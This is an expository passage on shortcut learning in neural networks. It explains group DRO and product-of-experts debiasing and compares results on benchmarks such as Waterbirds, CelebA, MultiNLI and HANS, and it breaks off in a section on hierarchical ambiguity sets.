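# Group distributionally robust optimisation and product-of-experts debiasing: how they work and how they compare on benchmarks with known shortcuts

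## Shortcuts in training data and the benchmarks that test for them

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) and product-of-experts (PoE) debiasing train neural networks to rely less on shortcuts. A shortcut, also called a spurious cue or dataset artefact, is a cue that predicts the correct label in the training data but is unreliable elsewhere. Group DRO sorts the training examples into groups and lowers the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. PoE debiasing trains the network alongside a second, simpler model that relies only on the shortcut, so learning the shortcut again does little to reduce the network's loss. Both ideas have older roots, but two papers from 2019 set the pattern for most later work. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied group DRO to large image and text networks. *Don't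 Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) applied PoE debiasing to visual question answering, sentence-pair classification and reading comprehension.

### How ordinary training comes to rely on a shortcut

Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a network trained to recognise cows can get most of its training photographs right by detecting grass. Such a network will fail when the cow is on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain the problem. The animal is the core feature, the part of the input that the task is meant to be about, and the grass is the shortcut.

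Nothing in the usual training procedure discourages the grass rule. That procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the network parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The loss $\ell$ is small when the network gives a high probability to the correct label $y_i$ of the input $x_i$, whatever features the network used. If grass is easier to detect than the outline of a cow and predicts the correct label 95% of the time, detecting grass removes most of the loss. The few cows on beaches add too little to the average loss to make the network learn a different rule.

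Text datasets also contain shortcuts. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the label "neutral"). To create the large datasets for this task, crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that words such as "nobody" and "never" strongly indicate a contradiction, presumably because negating something is a quick way to contradict it. They also trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. On MultiNLI, one of these datasets, it labelled 53.9% of the test examples correctly, compared with 35.4% for always guessing the most frequent label.

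An in-distribution test set, drawn in the same way as the training data, does not expose this shortcut. It comes from the same workers with the same habits, so the shortcut works there as well as it did in training. Gururangan and colleagues separated the test examples that their hypothesis-only classifier had solved from those it had not. The best of three full networks scored 77.0% on the whole MultiNLI test set, 87.6% on the examples the classifier had solved and 64.1% on the rest. The overall score does not show this gap, though the gap is not a clean measure of the shortcut, because the unsolved examples may well be harder for other reasons too.

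In the extreme case, the test set contains no exceptions to the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in one pair of image corners and the moons in the other pair. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes to other corners, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Most real datasets contain some exceptions, and it helps to measure accuracy on those separately.

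### Groups and three ways of scoring

A group is the set of examples that share the same label and the same value of the shortcut. A dataset with two labels and two backgrounds therefore has four groups, and one with three labels and a cue that is either present or absent has six. An example is shortcut-aligned if the shortcut points to the correct label and shortcut-conflicting if it points to a wrong one.

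Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels in photographs where nearly all the cows stand on grass and nearly all the camels on sand. The table gives invented results for an in-distribution test set of 1,000 photographs.

| Group | Shortcut | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | aligned | 480 | 468 | 97.5% |
| Cow on sand | conflicting | 20 | 8 | 40.0% |
| Camel on grass | conflicting | 20 | 12 | 60.0% |
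| Camel on sand | aligned | 480 | 456 | 95.0% |

The network gets 944 photographs right, so its average accuracy is 94.4%.

*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy in the last column, or $\min_g \text{acc}_g$, where $\text{acc}_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$. Here it is 40.0%, for cows on sand.

*Group-balanced accuracy* is the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, which here is $(97.5 + 40.0 + 60.0 + 95.0)/4 = 73.1\%$.

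*Accuracy on a challenge test set* is ordinary accuracy on data built so that a known shortcut fails. It depends on the proportion of examples from each group. If the set had 500 cows on sand and 500 camels on grass, and the network's accuracy on each group were the same as before, it would get 200 of the cows and 300 of the camels right, an accuracy of 50.0%. A challenge set with equal numbers from all four groups would give 73.1%, the same as group-balanced accuracy.

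This network can be compared with two other classifiers, one that uses only the background and one that is 90% accurate in every group.

| Classifier | Average | Worst-group | Group-balanced | Challenge set, conflicting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network above | 94.4% | 40.0% | 73.1% | 50.0% |
| Background only | 96.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| 90% in every group | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

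The average puts the background rule first and the only dependable classifier last. The other three columns reverse that order.

Training with ERM also weights each group in proportion to its size. If group $g$ has $n_g$ of the $n$ training examples and a mean loss of $L_g(\theta)$, the ERM objective equals $\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} L_g(\theta)$. In a training set with the proportions of the first table, cows on sand would carry 2% of the weight. A fall of 0.1 in the mean loss of each of the two large groups would offset a rise of up to 4.8 in the mean loss for cows on sand.

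Worst-group accuracy is noisy when groups are small. In a group of 20 photographs, each one accounts for five percentage points of accuracy, and the standard error of the 40.0% is about 11 points. Benchmark builders have dealt with this noise in different ways.

### Benchmarks with labelled groups

Sagawa and colleagues made **Waterbirds** by cutting birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, using the outlines supplied with it, and pasting them onto scenes from the Places collection. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background. Of its 4,795 images, 184 show landbirds on water and only 56 show waterbirds on land.

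In the validation and test sets, unlike the training set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. The main score is worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues also report an average, in which they weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set.

**CelebA** consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to say whether a person's hair is blond. The shortcut is gender, and its correlation with hair colour occurs naturally in the photographs. Of the 162,770 training images, 22,880 show blond women and 1,387 show blond men. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that the rest show 71,629 women and 66,874 men who are not blond. Being a man is a strong cue for "not blond", since only 2% of the men are blond, but being a woman is not a cue for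 "blond", since three quarters of the women are not blond either. A classifier that used only gender would therefore do best to answer "not blond" every time, and it would be right for 85% of the training images. The standard split has no balanced test set because researchers cannot create more photographs of blond men. The score is again worst-group accuracy, and the worst group is usually blond men.

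**MultiNLI with negation groups** uses the shortcut that Gururangan and colleagues described. Sagawa and colleagues marked every hypothesis that contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", and crossed that mark with the three labels. Their training set has 206,175 sentence pairs:

| Label | With a negation word | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 11,158 | 57,498 |
| Neutral | 1,992 | 66,630 |
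| Entailment | 1,521 | 67,376 |

When the hypothesis contains a negation word, the label is "contradiction" 76% of the time. But only 7% of hypotheses contain one, so this shortcut affects far less of the data than the background does in Waterbirds. The smallest group is entailment with negation, but standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with a negation word, according to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). The official test labels are not public, and the online leaderboard that uses them does not report accuracy by group, so Sagawa and colleagues pooled the public data and split it into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. Scores on this split are therefore not comparable with ordinary MultiNLI scores.

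**CivilComments-WILDS** contains comments on online articles, each labelled as toxic or not. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) recounts that the comment platform Civil Comments closed in 2017 and released its archive for research. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models on data that differs from their training data, includes a version with 269,038 training comments. At least ten crowd workers judged each comment, and the majority decided whether it counts as toxic. Annotators also recorded whether a comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White.

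The shortcut is the mention of an identity. In the test set, about 32% of the comments that mention Black people are toxic, against 9% of those that mention Christians, and a classifier can learn this difference and flag harmless comments because of the identity they mention. Eight identities and two labels make 16 groups, and the score is the lowest of the 16 accuracies. Without the split by label, a model that wrongly flags harmless comments about one identity could look as good as a model that misses abuse of another. The groups overlap, unlike those in Waterbirds, because one comment can mention several identities. Many comments mention none. The smallest group, toxic comments about other religions, still has 520 test examples. *WILDS* cautions that people may disagree more about comments on some identities than on others, in which case part of a low worst-group accuracy comes from noisy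 labels.

### Challenge test sets

**HANS** also concerns natural language inference, but its shortcut is word overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks predict "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. This rule correctly predicts that "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer", but wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor". In the MultiNLI training data, they counted 2,158 pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. Those 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a network can learn a separate rule for that.

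HANS tests the general rule and two narrower ones, one for hypotheses that are an unbroken stretch of the premise and one for hypotheses that are a complete grammatical unit of it. For each of the three rules, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates that obey the rule and five that break it, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. They kept to plausible sentences and to verbs that occur in MultiNLI, so that a failure would not simply reflect strange vocabulary. Researchers train a model on MultiNLI and test it on HANS, counting both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment", which makes chance accuracy 50%. A model that always answers "entailment" also gets 50%, so accuracy on the rule-breaking half is more informative than overall accuracy.

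**VQA-CP v2** tests visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image. The shortcut is the question type, meaning the question's first few words, because some answers are far more common than others for a given type. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, built the benchmark from the training and validation questions of an existing dataset, VQA v2. They pooled these questions and bundled those with the same type and answer. They then assigned each whole bundle to either the new training set (about 438,000 questions) or the new test set (about 220,000). Clark and colleagues note that the most common answer to questions beginning with "What sport" is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

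Models are scored on accuracy, both overall and separately for yes/no questions, number questions and all other questions. Always giving the most common training answer for the question type yields 32.1% on the original VQA v2 and 8.8% on VQA-CP v2. The second figure would be zero if the human annotators always agreed with one another. The shortcut therefore leads to wrong answers on VQA-CP v2, which makes the test harsher than one where the shortcut is merely useless. A model could also gain accuracy by avoiding common training answers, without making better use of the image.

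### Two habits of testing

Group DRO was developed alongside the first kind of benchmark and PoE alongside the second, partly because the methods have different requirements. Basic group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and once the labels exist, scoring each group is easy. PoE requires a model of the shortcut instead. Clark and colleagues used no group labels; they trained on the biased data and tested on sets where the shortcut fails, including VQA-CP v2 and HANS. Some of their shortcuts would be hard to divide into groups. In reading comprehension, for example, the shortcut was how closely a passage's wording resembles the question, which has no short list of values.

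The two literatures therefore report results that are rarely comparable, even when they share a corpus. Both use MultiNLI, but the group DRO results concern negation words and the PoE results usually concern word overlap. A network could learn to ignore "never" but still rely on overlap, and it would then do well on the negation measure and badly on the overlap measure. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) ran several kinds of method on the same networks and treated worst-group accuracy on the negation groups as secondary to HANS, because negation was also one of the cues the networks had been trained to ignore.

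All six benchmarks date from 2020 or earlier, and several are still standard. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), for example, uses Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that results on Waterbirds and CelebA correlate only mildly, so a good score on one benchmark is weak evidence of a good score on another.

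## Group DRO: minimising the loss of the worst group

ERM weights each group by its share of the training data, which suits a model only if the groups appear in the same proportions when it is used. Those proportions are usually unknown in advance. Group DRO minimises the highest average loss that any possible proportions could produce.

Group DRO is a special case of distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst distribution in a chosen set, called the uncertainty set. Earlier work often used every distribution within a certain distance of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues point out that such a broad set can produce overly pessimistic models, because the worst distribution in it may be one that would never occur. Using groups to define the set makes it narrower. Hu and colleagues proposed this idea in 2018 for changes in how often each label occurs, and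 Oren and colleagues used it in 2019 for text from several sources.

### From every mixture to a single group

Suppose there are $m$ groups, and let $P_g$ be the distribution of examples within group $g$. The uncertainty set of group DRO contains every mixture of the groups:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1 \Big\}$$

The goal is to find the parameters whose expected loss on the worst of these mixtures is smallest:

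$$\min_{\theta} \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$$

There are infinitely many mixtures, but only $m$ of them matter. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the expected loss on group $g$, the expected loss on a mixture is $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, a weighted average of the group losses. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is there. The worst mixture is therefore always a single group, or a tie between several, and the objective becomes

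$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

The invented cow-and-camel network has its highest error rate, 60%, on cows on sand, so its error rate on any mixture of the four groups cannot exceed 60%.

The argument requires the loss to be an average over examples, as the usual classification losses are. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) notes that the argument fails when the loss is a ratio of two expectations, as it is for some methods of compressing data into fewer dimensions. A model that does well on every group is then not guaranteed to do well on mixtures of them.

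Training uses the mean loss over the training examples in group $g$ in place of $L_g$. The network does not take the group label as input, so it does not need the label at test time.

### The training algorithm

Taking the maximum literally would be awkward with small batches of data. Finding the worst group means computing the loss of all of them, and the answer may change from one step to the next. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep the mixture weights as explicit variables and solve

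$$\min_{\theta} \max_{q} \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta)$$

by updating $q$ and $\theta$ in turn. One step of their algorithm goes as follows:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, each with equal probability, and draw a training example $(x, y)$ from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta; x, y))$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size. The higher the loss, the larger the increase.
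3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Update the network by $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; x, y)$. This is an ordinary gradient step, scaled by the new weight of the group.

The same rule works when a batch contains examples from every group. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) replace the loss on one example with the mean loss of each group. Suppose four groups start with equal weights, the step size $\eta_q$ is 0.1, and the mean losses are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 2.0.

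| Group | Old weight | Loss | Multiplier $e^{0.1 \times \text{loss}}$ | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.010 | 0.2525 | 0.236 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.010 | 0.2525 | 0.236 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.041 | 0.2602 | 0.243 |
| D | 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.221 | 0.3054 | 0.285 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 1.0706, gives the last column. A gradient descent step on $0.236 L_A + 0.236 L_B + 0.243 L_C + 0.285 L_D$ then updates the network.

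One step changes the weights little, but if the losses stayed the same for ten steps, group D would hold 67% of the weight. In practice, group D's loss falls as the network learns that group, so its weight grows more slowly. After $T$ steps from equal weights, $q_g$ is proportional to $\exp(\eta_q \sum_t L_g^{(t)})$, so the weights depend on all the losses so far. A group that was hard at the start keeps a high weight until the other groups have accumulated as much loss.

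This gradual shift is the main difference from Oren and colleagues' algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found that version unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training for the same number of epochs (passes through the data), because computing the loss and its gradient takes most of the time in both.

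### What the convergence result covers

Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the amount by which the worst-group loss exceeds its minimum when the parameters are the average over the first $T$ steps. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \le \frac{2\sqrt{10}\; m K}{\sqrt{T}}, \qquad K = \sqrt{a^2 b^2 + c^2 \log m}$$

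where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradient and the loss. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

The proof assumes that the loss is a convex function of the parameters, so that any local minimum is also a global one. This is true of logistic regression but not of the neural networks in the benchmarks, where the evidence for the algorithm is experimental. The bound also applies to the expected loss over each group's distribution and assumes fresh examples at every step, whereas a network trained on a few thousand photographs reuses each one hundreds of times.

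The factor $m$ is larger than it needs to be. It arises because the algorithm samples one group at a time and the proof multiplies the result by $m$ to represent all the groups, which makes the estimates noisy. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of examples needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ from the order of $m^2 \log m / \varepsilon^2$ to $m \log m / \varepsilon^2$. It does this either by drawing one example from every group at each step or by using past losses to decide which group to sample next. No method can do better than the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) obtains a rate of $\sqrt{\log m / T}$ for training spread over many machines, with a guarantee for the model on each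 machine. Such improvements are modest for Waterbirds, which has four groups.

### When the network fits all its training data

A large network can classify every training example correctly, including the rare ones. Every group's loss is then close to zero, so the average and maximum are too. At that point, a network that is optimal for ERM is also optimal for group DRO, and changing the weights cannot help because almost no loss is left to weight.

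Sagawa and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained networks to convergence with standard settings. They used ResNet-50, a common image network, for Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT for MultiNLI. Both ERM and group DRO reached at least 99% training accuracy on the worst group. Worst-group test accuracy was much lower, at 41.1% with either method on CelebA, and 65.7% with ERM and 66.4% with group DRO on MultiNLI. The networks had presumably memorised the rare examples without learning a rule that carried over to new ones. Waterbirds was a partial exception, with a worst-group test accuracy of 60.0% for ERM and 76.9% for group DRO.

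Zhai and colleagues worked out why the weights stop mattering. When a linear model with more parameters than training examples is trained with the squared loss, each gradient step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the parameters. However the weights vary, the parameters always equal their starting values plus a linear combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the labels, so any weighting that brings the training loss to zero reaches the same parameters as ERM.

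They checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They also extended the proof to very wide neural networks and showed that, for linear classifiers with the logistic loss, all these methods approach the same decision boundary. The theory assumes infinitely long training and wider networks than those used in practice, so it does not rule out results like the one on Waterbirds.

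The remedy is to stop the network from fitting every training example, which Sagawa and colleagues tried in two ways. The first was a strong $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss and so favours small parameters. They raised $\lambda$ from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The second was to stop training early, after one epoch for the image networks and three for BERT. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

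| Dataset | Regularisation | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
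| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

When the network can no longer fit every training example, the choice of objective affects which ones it fits. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified only 35.7% of the rare group's training examples correctly, while group DRO reached 97.5% training accuracy on its worst group. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to new images. For BERT, penalties with $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 10 left worst-group accuracy the same or lower.

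Consistent with this pattern, Zhai and colleagues proved that the model stays close to the ERM solution if the penalty is too weak to raise the training loss noticeably. On the six digits, all three methods still reached the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1, but reached different parameters with a penalty of 10.

However, the largest gaps in the table exaggerate group DRO's advantage over ERM. Strong regularisation lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%, and nobody who cared about the worst group would choose that setting for ERM. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for group DRO on Waterbirds, 47.8% and 88.9% on CelebA, and 66.4% and 77.7% on MultiNLI. Group DRO's advantage is still large, but on Waterbirds it falls from 63 points to 28.

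### Adjusting for small and difficult groups

Even with a strong penalty, small groups lose more accuracy between training and test. In the group DRO model for Waterbirds, the difference was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. Equal training losses would therefore lead to unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding a term that depends on the group's size $n_g$:

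$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \left\{ \hat{L}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

Here $\hat{L}_g$ is the mean training loss of the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. The square root follows the form of standard bounds on the gap between training and test loss. With $C = 2$, the best value on the Waterbirds validation set, the added term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. This raises the small group's loss by 0.23 more than the large group's, which pushes the algorithm to reduce the small group's training loss further.

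Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while the average fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps differed less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Too large a constant overcompensates, and at $C = 4$ on Waterbirds the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones. The same term would have no effect in ERM, because adding a constant to an average does not change where its minimum lies.

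Group DRO can also do damage when some groups are harder than others. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, consider a group whose examples come from bad cameras. Its loss stays high whatever the network does, so group DRO optimises for that group alone and may greatly increase the loss on other groups for a small improvement on this one. They suggest subtracting a constant $r_g$ from each group's loss, for instance the lowest loss that a model trained only for that group can reach. With that choice, group DRO minimises the largest gap between a group's loss and its lowest achievable loss. If the achievable losses are themselves unacceptable, they see no point in running group DRO until someone has improved the data or the model. Zhang and colleagues propose minimising the average loss of the $k$ worst groups, so that a single outlier group cannot dominate training.

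### Group DRO against fixed weights

A simpler way to help rare groups is to give them more weight from the start. The weight is usually the inverse of the group's frequency, which amounts to sampling all groups equally often. Whether group DRO improves on this depends partly on the shape of the loss.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is convex (and some technical conditions hold), there is a fixed weighting of the groups for which the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted average loss. The minimisation over $\theta$ and the maximisation over $q$ can then be swapped, and the $q$ that solves the swapped problem gives these weights. Finding them is as hard as solving the group DRO problem itself, and inverse-frequency weights are only a guess at them.

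Without convexity, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues show this with a dataset of two points and a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The group DRO solution $\theta^*$ has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but any weighted average has its minimum at one of two other values, $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$, where the worst-case loss is 1.0. For example, the two points could have losses of 0 and 1.0 at $\theta_1$, 1.0 and 0 at $\theta_2$, and 0.6 each at $\theta^*$. Fitting the point with the larger weight perfectly then gives a weighted average loss of at most 0.5, compared with 0.6 at $\theta^*$. This cannot happen with convex losses, because the loss on each point halfway between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ would be at most 0.5, which is below the worst-case loss at $\theta^*$.

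In practice, the counterexample supports group DRO less than it may seem to. Słowik and Bottou showed that even with non-convex losses, a group DRO solution is a stationary point of some fixed weighting, where the gradient of the weighted average is zero. That point need not be a minimum and can even be a maximum, but in such cases algorithms that adjust weights and follow gradients also fail to find the solution. Słowik and Bottou conclude that there is no substantial practical difference between running such an algorithm and minimising a well-chosen weighted average. On this account, group DRO contributes the search for good weights during training.

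The experiments suggest that the search can be worthwhile. Sagawa and colleagues compared the tuned methods' worst-group accuracy, with the standard error in brackets.

| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

On the two image datasets, upweighting achieves most of group DRO's improvement over ERM. The remaining gap of a few points may be partly due to the group adjustment, which only group DRO used. On MultiNLI, upweighting does worse than ERM. Sampling the six groups equally makes each entailment pair with a negation word appear about 44 times as often as one without, and the network fit the rare group better but the others worse. Group DRO would have reduced the rare group's weight as soon as its loss had fallen.

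### The case for simple data balancing

In 2021, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues argued in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that group DRO's advantage over balancing was mostly small. They balanced groups either by reweighting, which draws examples from every group equally often, as in the comparison above, or by subsampling, which randomly discards examples before training until every group is the size of the smallest. Subsampling leaves 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA.

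For each method and dataset they tried 50 random combinations of settings such as learning rate, batch size and penalty strength, and ran each combination five times. They then picked the combination and the stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The networks were again ResNet-50 and BERT. For CivilComments they trained group DRO on four coarse groups, defined by toxicity and by whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities. These are the mean test scores for the worst group:

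| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighted groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampled groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the highest mean only because of its result on MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, and Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the methods that use group labels. ERM also does far better in their experiments than in those of Sagawa and colleagues, with 79.7% on CelebA instead of 47.8%. The wider search over settings is a likely reason, and if so, part of the original gap between ERM and group DRO came from tuning.

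Subsampling was also faster, with a median of 5 minutes per epoch against 39 for group DRO. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak penalties and no early stopping, subsampling lost 1.5 points on average, while group DRO lost 10.3 and reweighting 12. Zhai and colleagues' argument helps explain the difference. Reweighting leaves the network with the same examples to fit, so it ends up near the solution it would reach without reweighting, whereas subsampling removes most of the examples that support the shortcut.

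Two research groups independently found MultiNLI to be the clear exception, with nearly identical scores for group DRO (77.7% and 78.0%). Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic when a shortcut affects only a small part of the data. Negation words occur in 7% of the hypotheses, so the network has to learn much else to do the task. Subsampling discards about 96% of the training pairs to remove this one correlation, whereas group DRO can put extra weight on the affected pairs and still learn from the rest. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the results on all four datasets.

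LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found pitfalls in balancing classes, which needs no group labels. They trained their networks without early stopping. Sampling the smaller class more often helped at first on CelebA and CivilComments, but worst-group accuracy then collapsed to the level reached without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting on the few examples that the network sees repeatedly. Discarding examples from the larger class worked well on CelebA but hurt on Waterbirds, because cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds also cuts the 184 landbirds on water to about 56. Discarding only some of the larger class and then sampling the smaller class more often gave better results than either technique alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Larger networks generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only when the balancing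 suited the dataset.

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) raised a more basic objection to balancing in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. They showed that balanced data often differ from what one would get by removing only the unwanted dependence, and that balancing can interfere with regularisation. Whether balancing works depends on the causal relationships between the label, the shortcut and the input.

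### Imperfect and uncertain group labels

All of these results depend on knowing each example's group, but real group labels contain errors or miss the actual shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem on CelebA. They replaced the gender label with a related one, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes (eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face). These five attributes and hair colour define 64 groups. Group DRO trained on these groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when trained on the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM with the same strong penalty. A good proxy preserved most of the benefit, but the test gives little evidence about cases where no available attribute is close to the real shortcut.

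Some examples have no clear group in the first place. A Waterbirds background may show both water and land. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, let an example belong to several groups at once. If $p_{ig}$ is the estimated probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, the loss of the group becomes

$$\frac{1}{\tilde{n}_g} \sum_i p_{ig}\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i), \qquad \tilde{n}_g = \sum_i p_{ig}$$

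If the background of a landbird photograph is land with probability 0.7 and water with probability 0.3, the photograph counts towards both landbird groups in those proportions. If every probability is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to ordinary group DRO. Ghosal and Li estimate the probabilities with a second classifier, trained on a small set of examples with known groups.

Using only the validation set's group labels, they reached worst-group accuracies of 91.0% on Waterbirds, 90.0% on CelebA, 78.9% on MultiNLI and 73.6% on CivilComments. Group DRO with group labels for all the training data scored 90.7%, 88.7%, 77.5% and 69.1%. With three runs per score, most of these differences are within the noise. A more informative comparison changed only whether the second classifier output a probability or a definite group. Probabilities raised worst-group accuracy from 88.0% to 91.0% on Waterbirds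 and from 88.6% to 90.0% on CelebA, so it is worth keeping the classifier's uncertainty when it supplies the groups.

### Shifts inside a group

Group DRO protects against changes in the proportions of the groups, but it assumes that the distribution of examples within each group stays the same. That is a risky assumption for a group with 56 training images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found group DRO simple to tune, though slower than ERM. It also noted that a small group's training examples may not represent the group, which limits how well the network can do on new ones.

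Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, enlarge the uncertainty set to cover this case. ("Ambiguity set" is another name for it.) The proportions of the groups can change freely, as before, and the distribution within each group can also move by a limited distance. They measure that distance on the network's internal features, the output $z(x)$ of its last layer before the classifier, since small changes there are more meaningful than changes to individual pixels. In practice they minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss:

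$$\min_{\theta} \max_{q} \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\, \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\Big[ \max_{\lVert z' - z(x) \rVert \le \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}} \ell(\theta; z', y) \Big]$$

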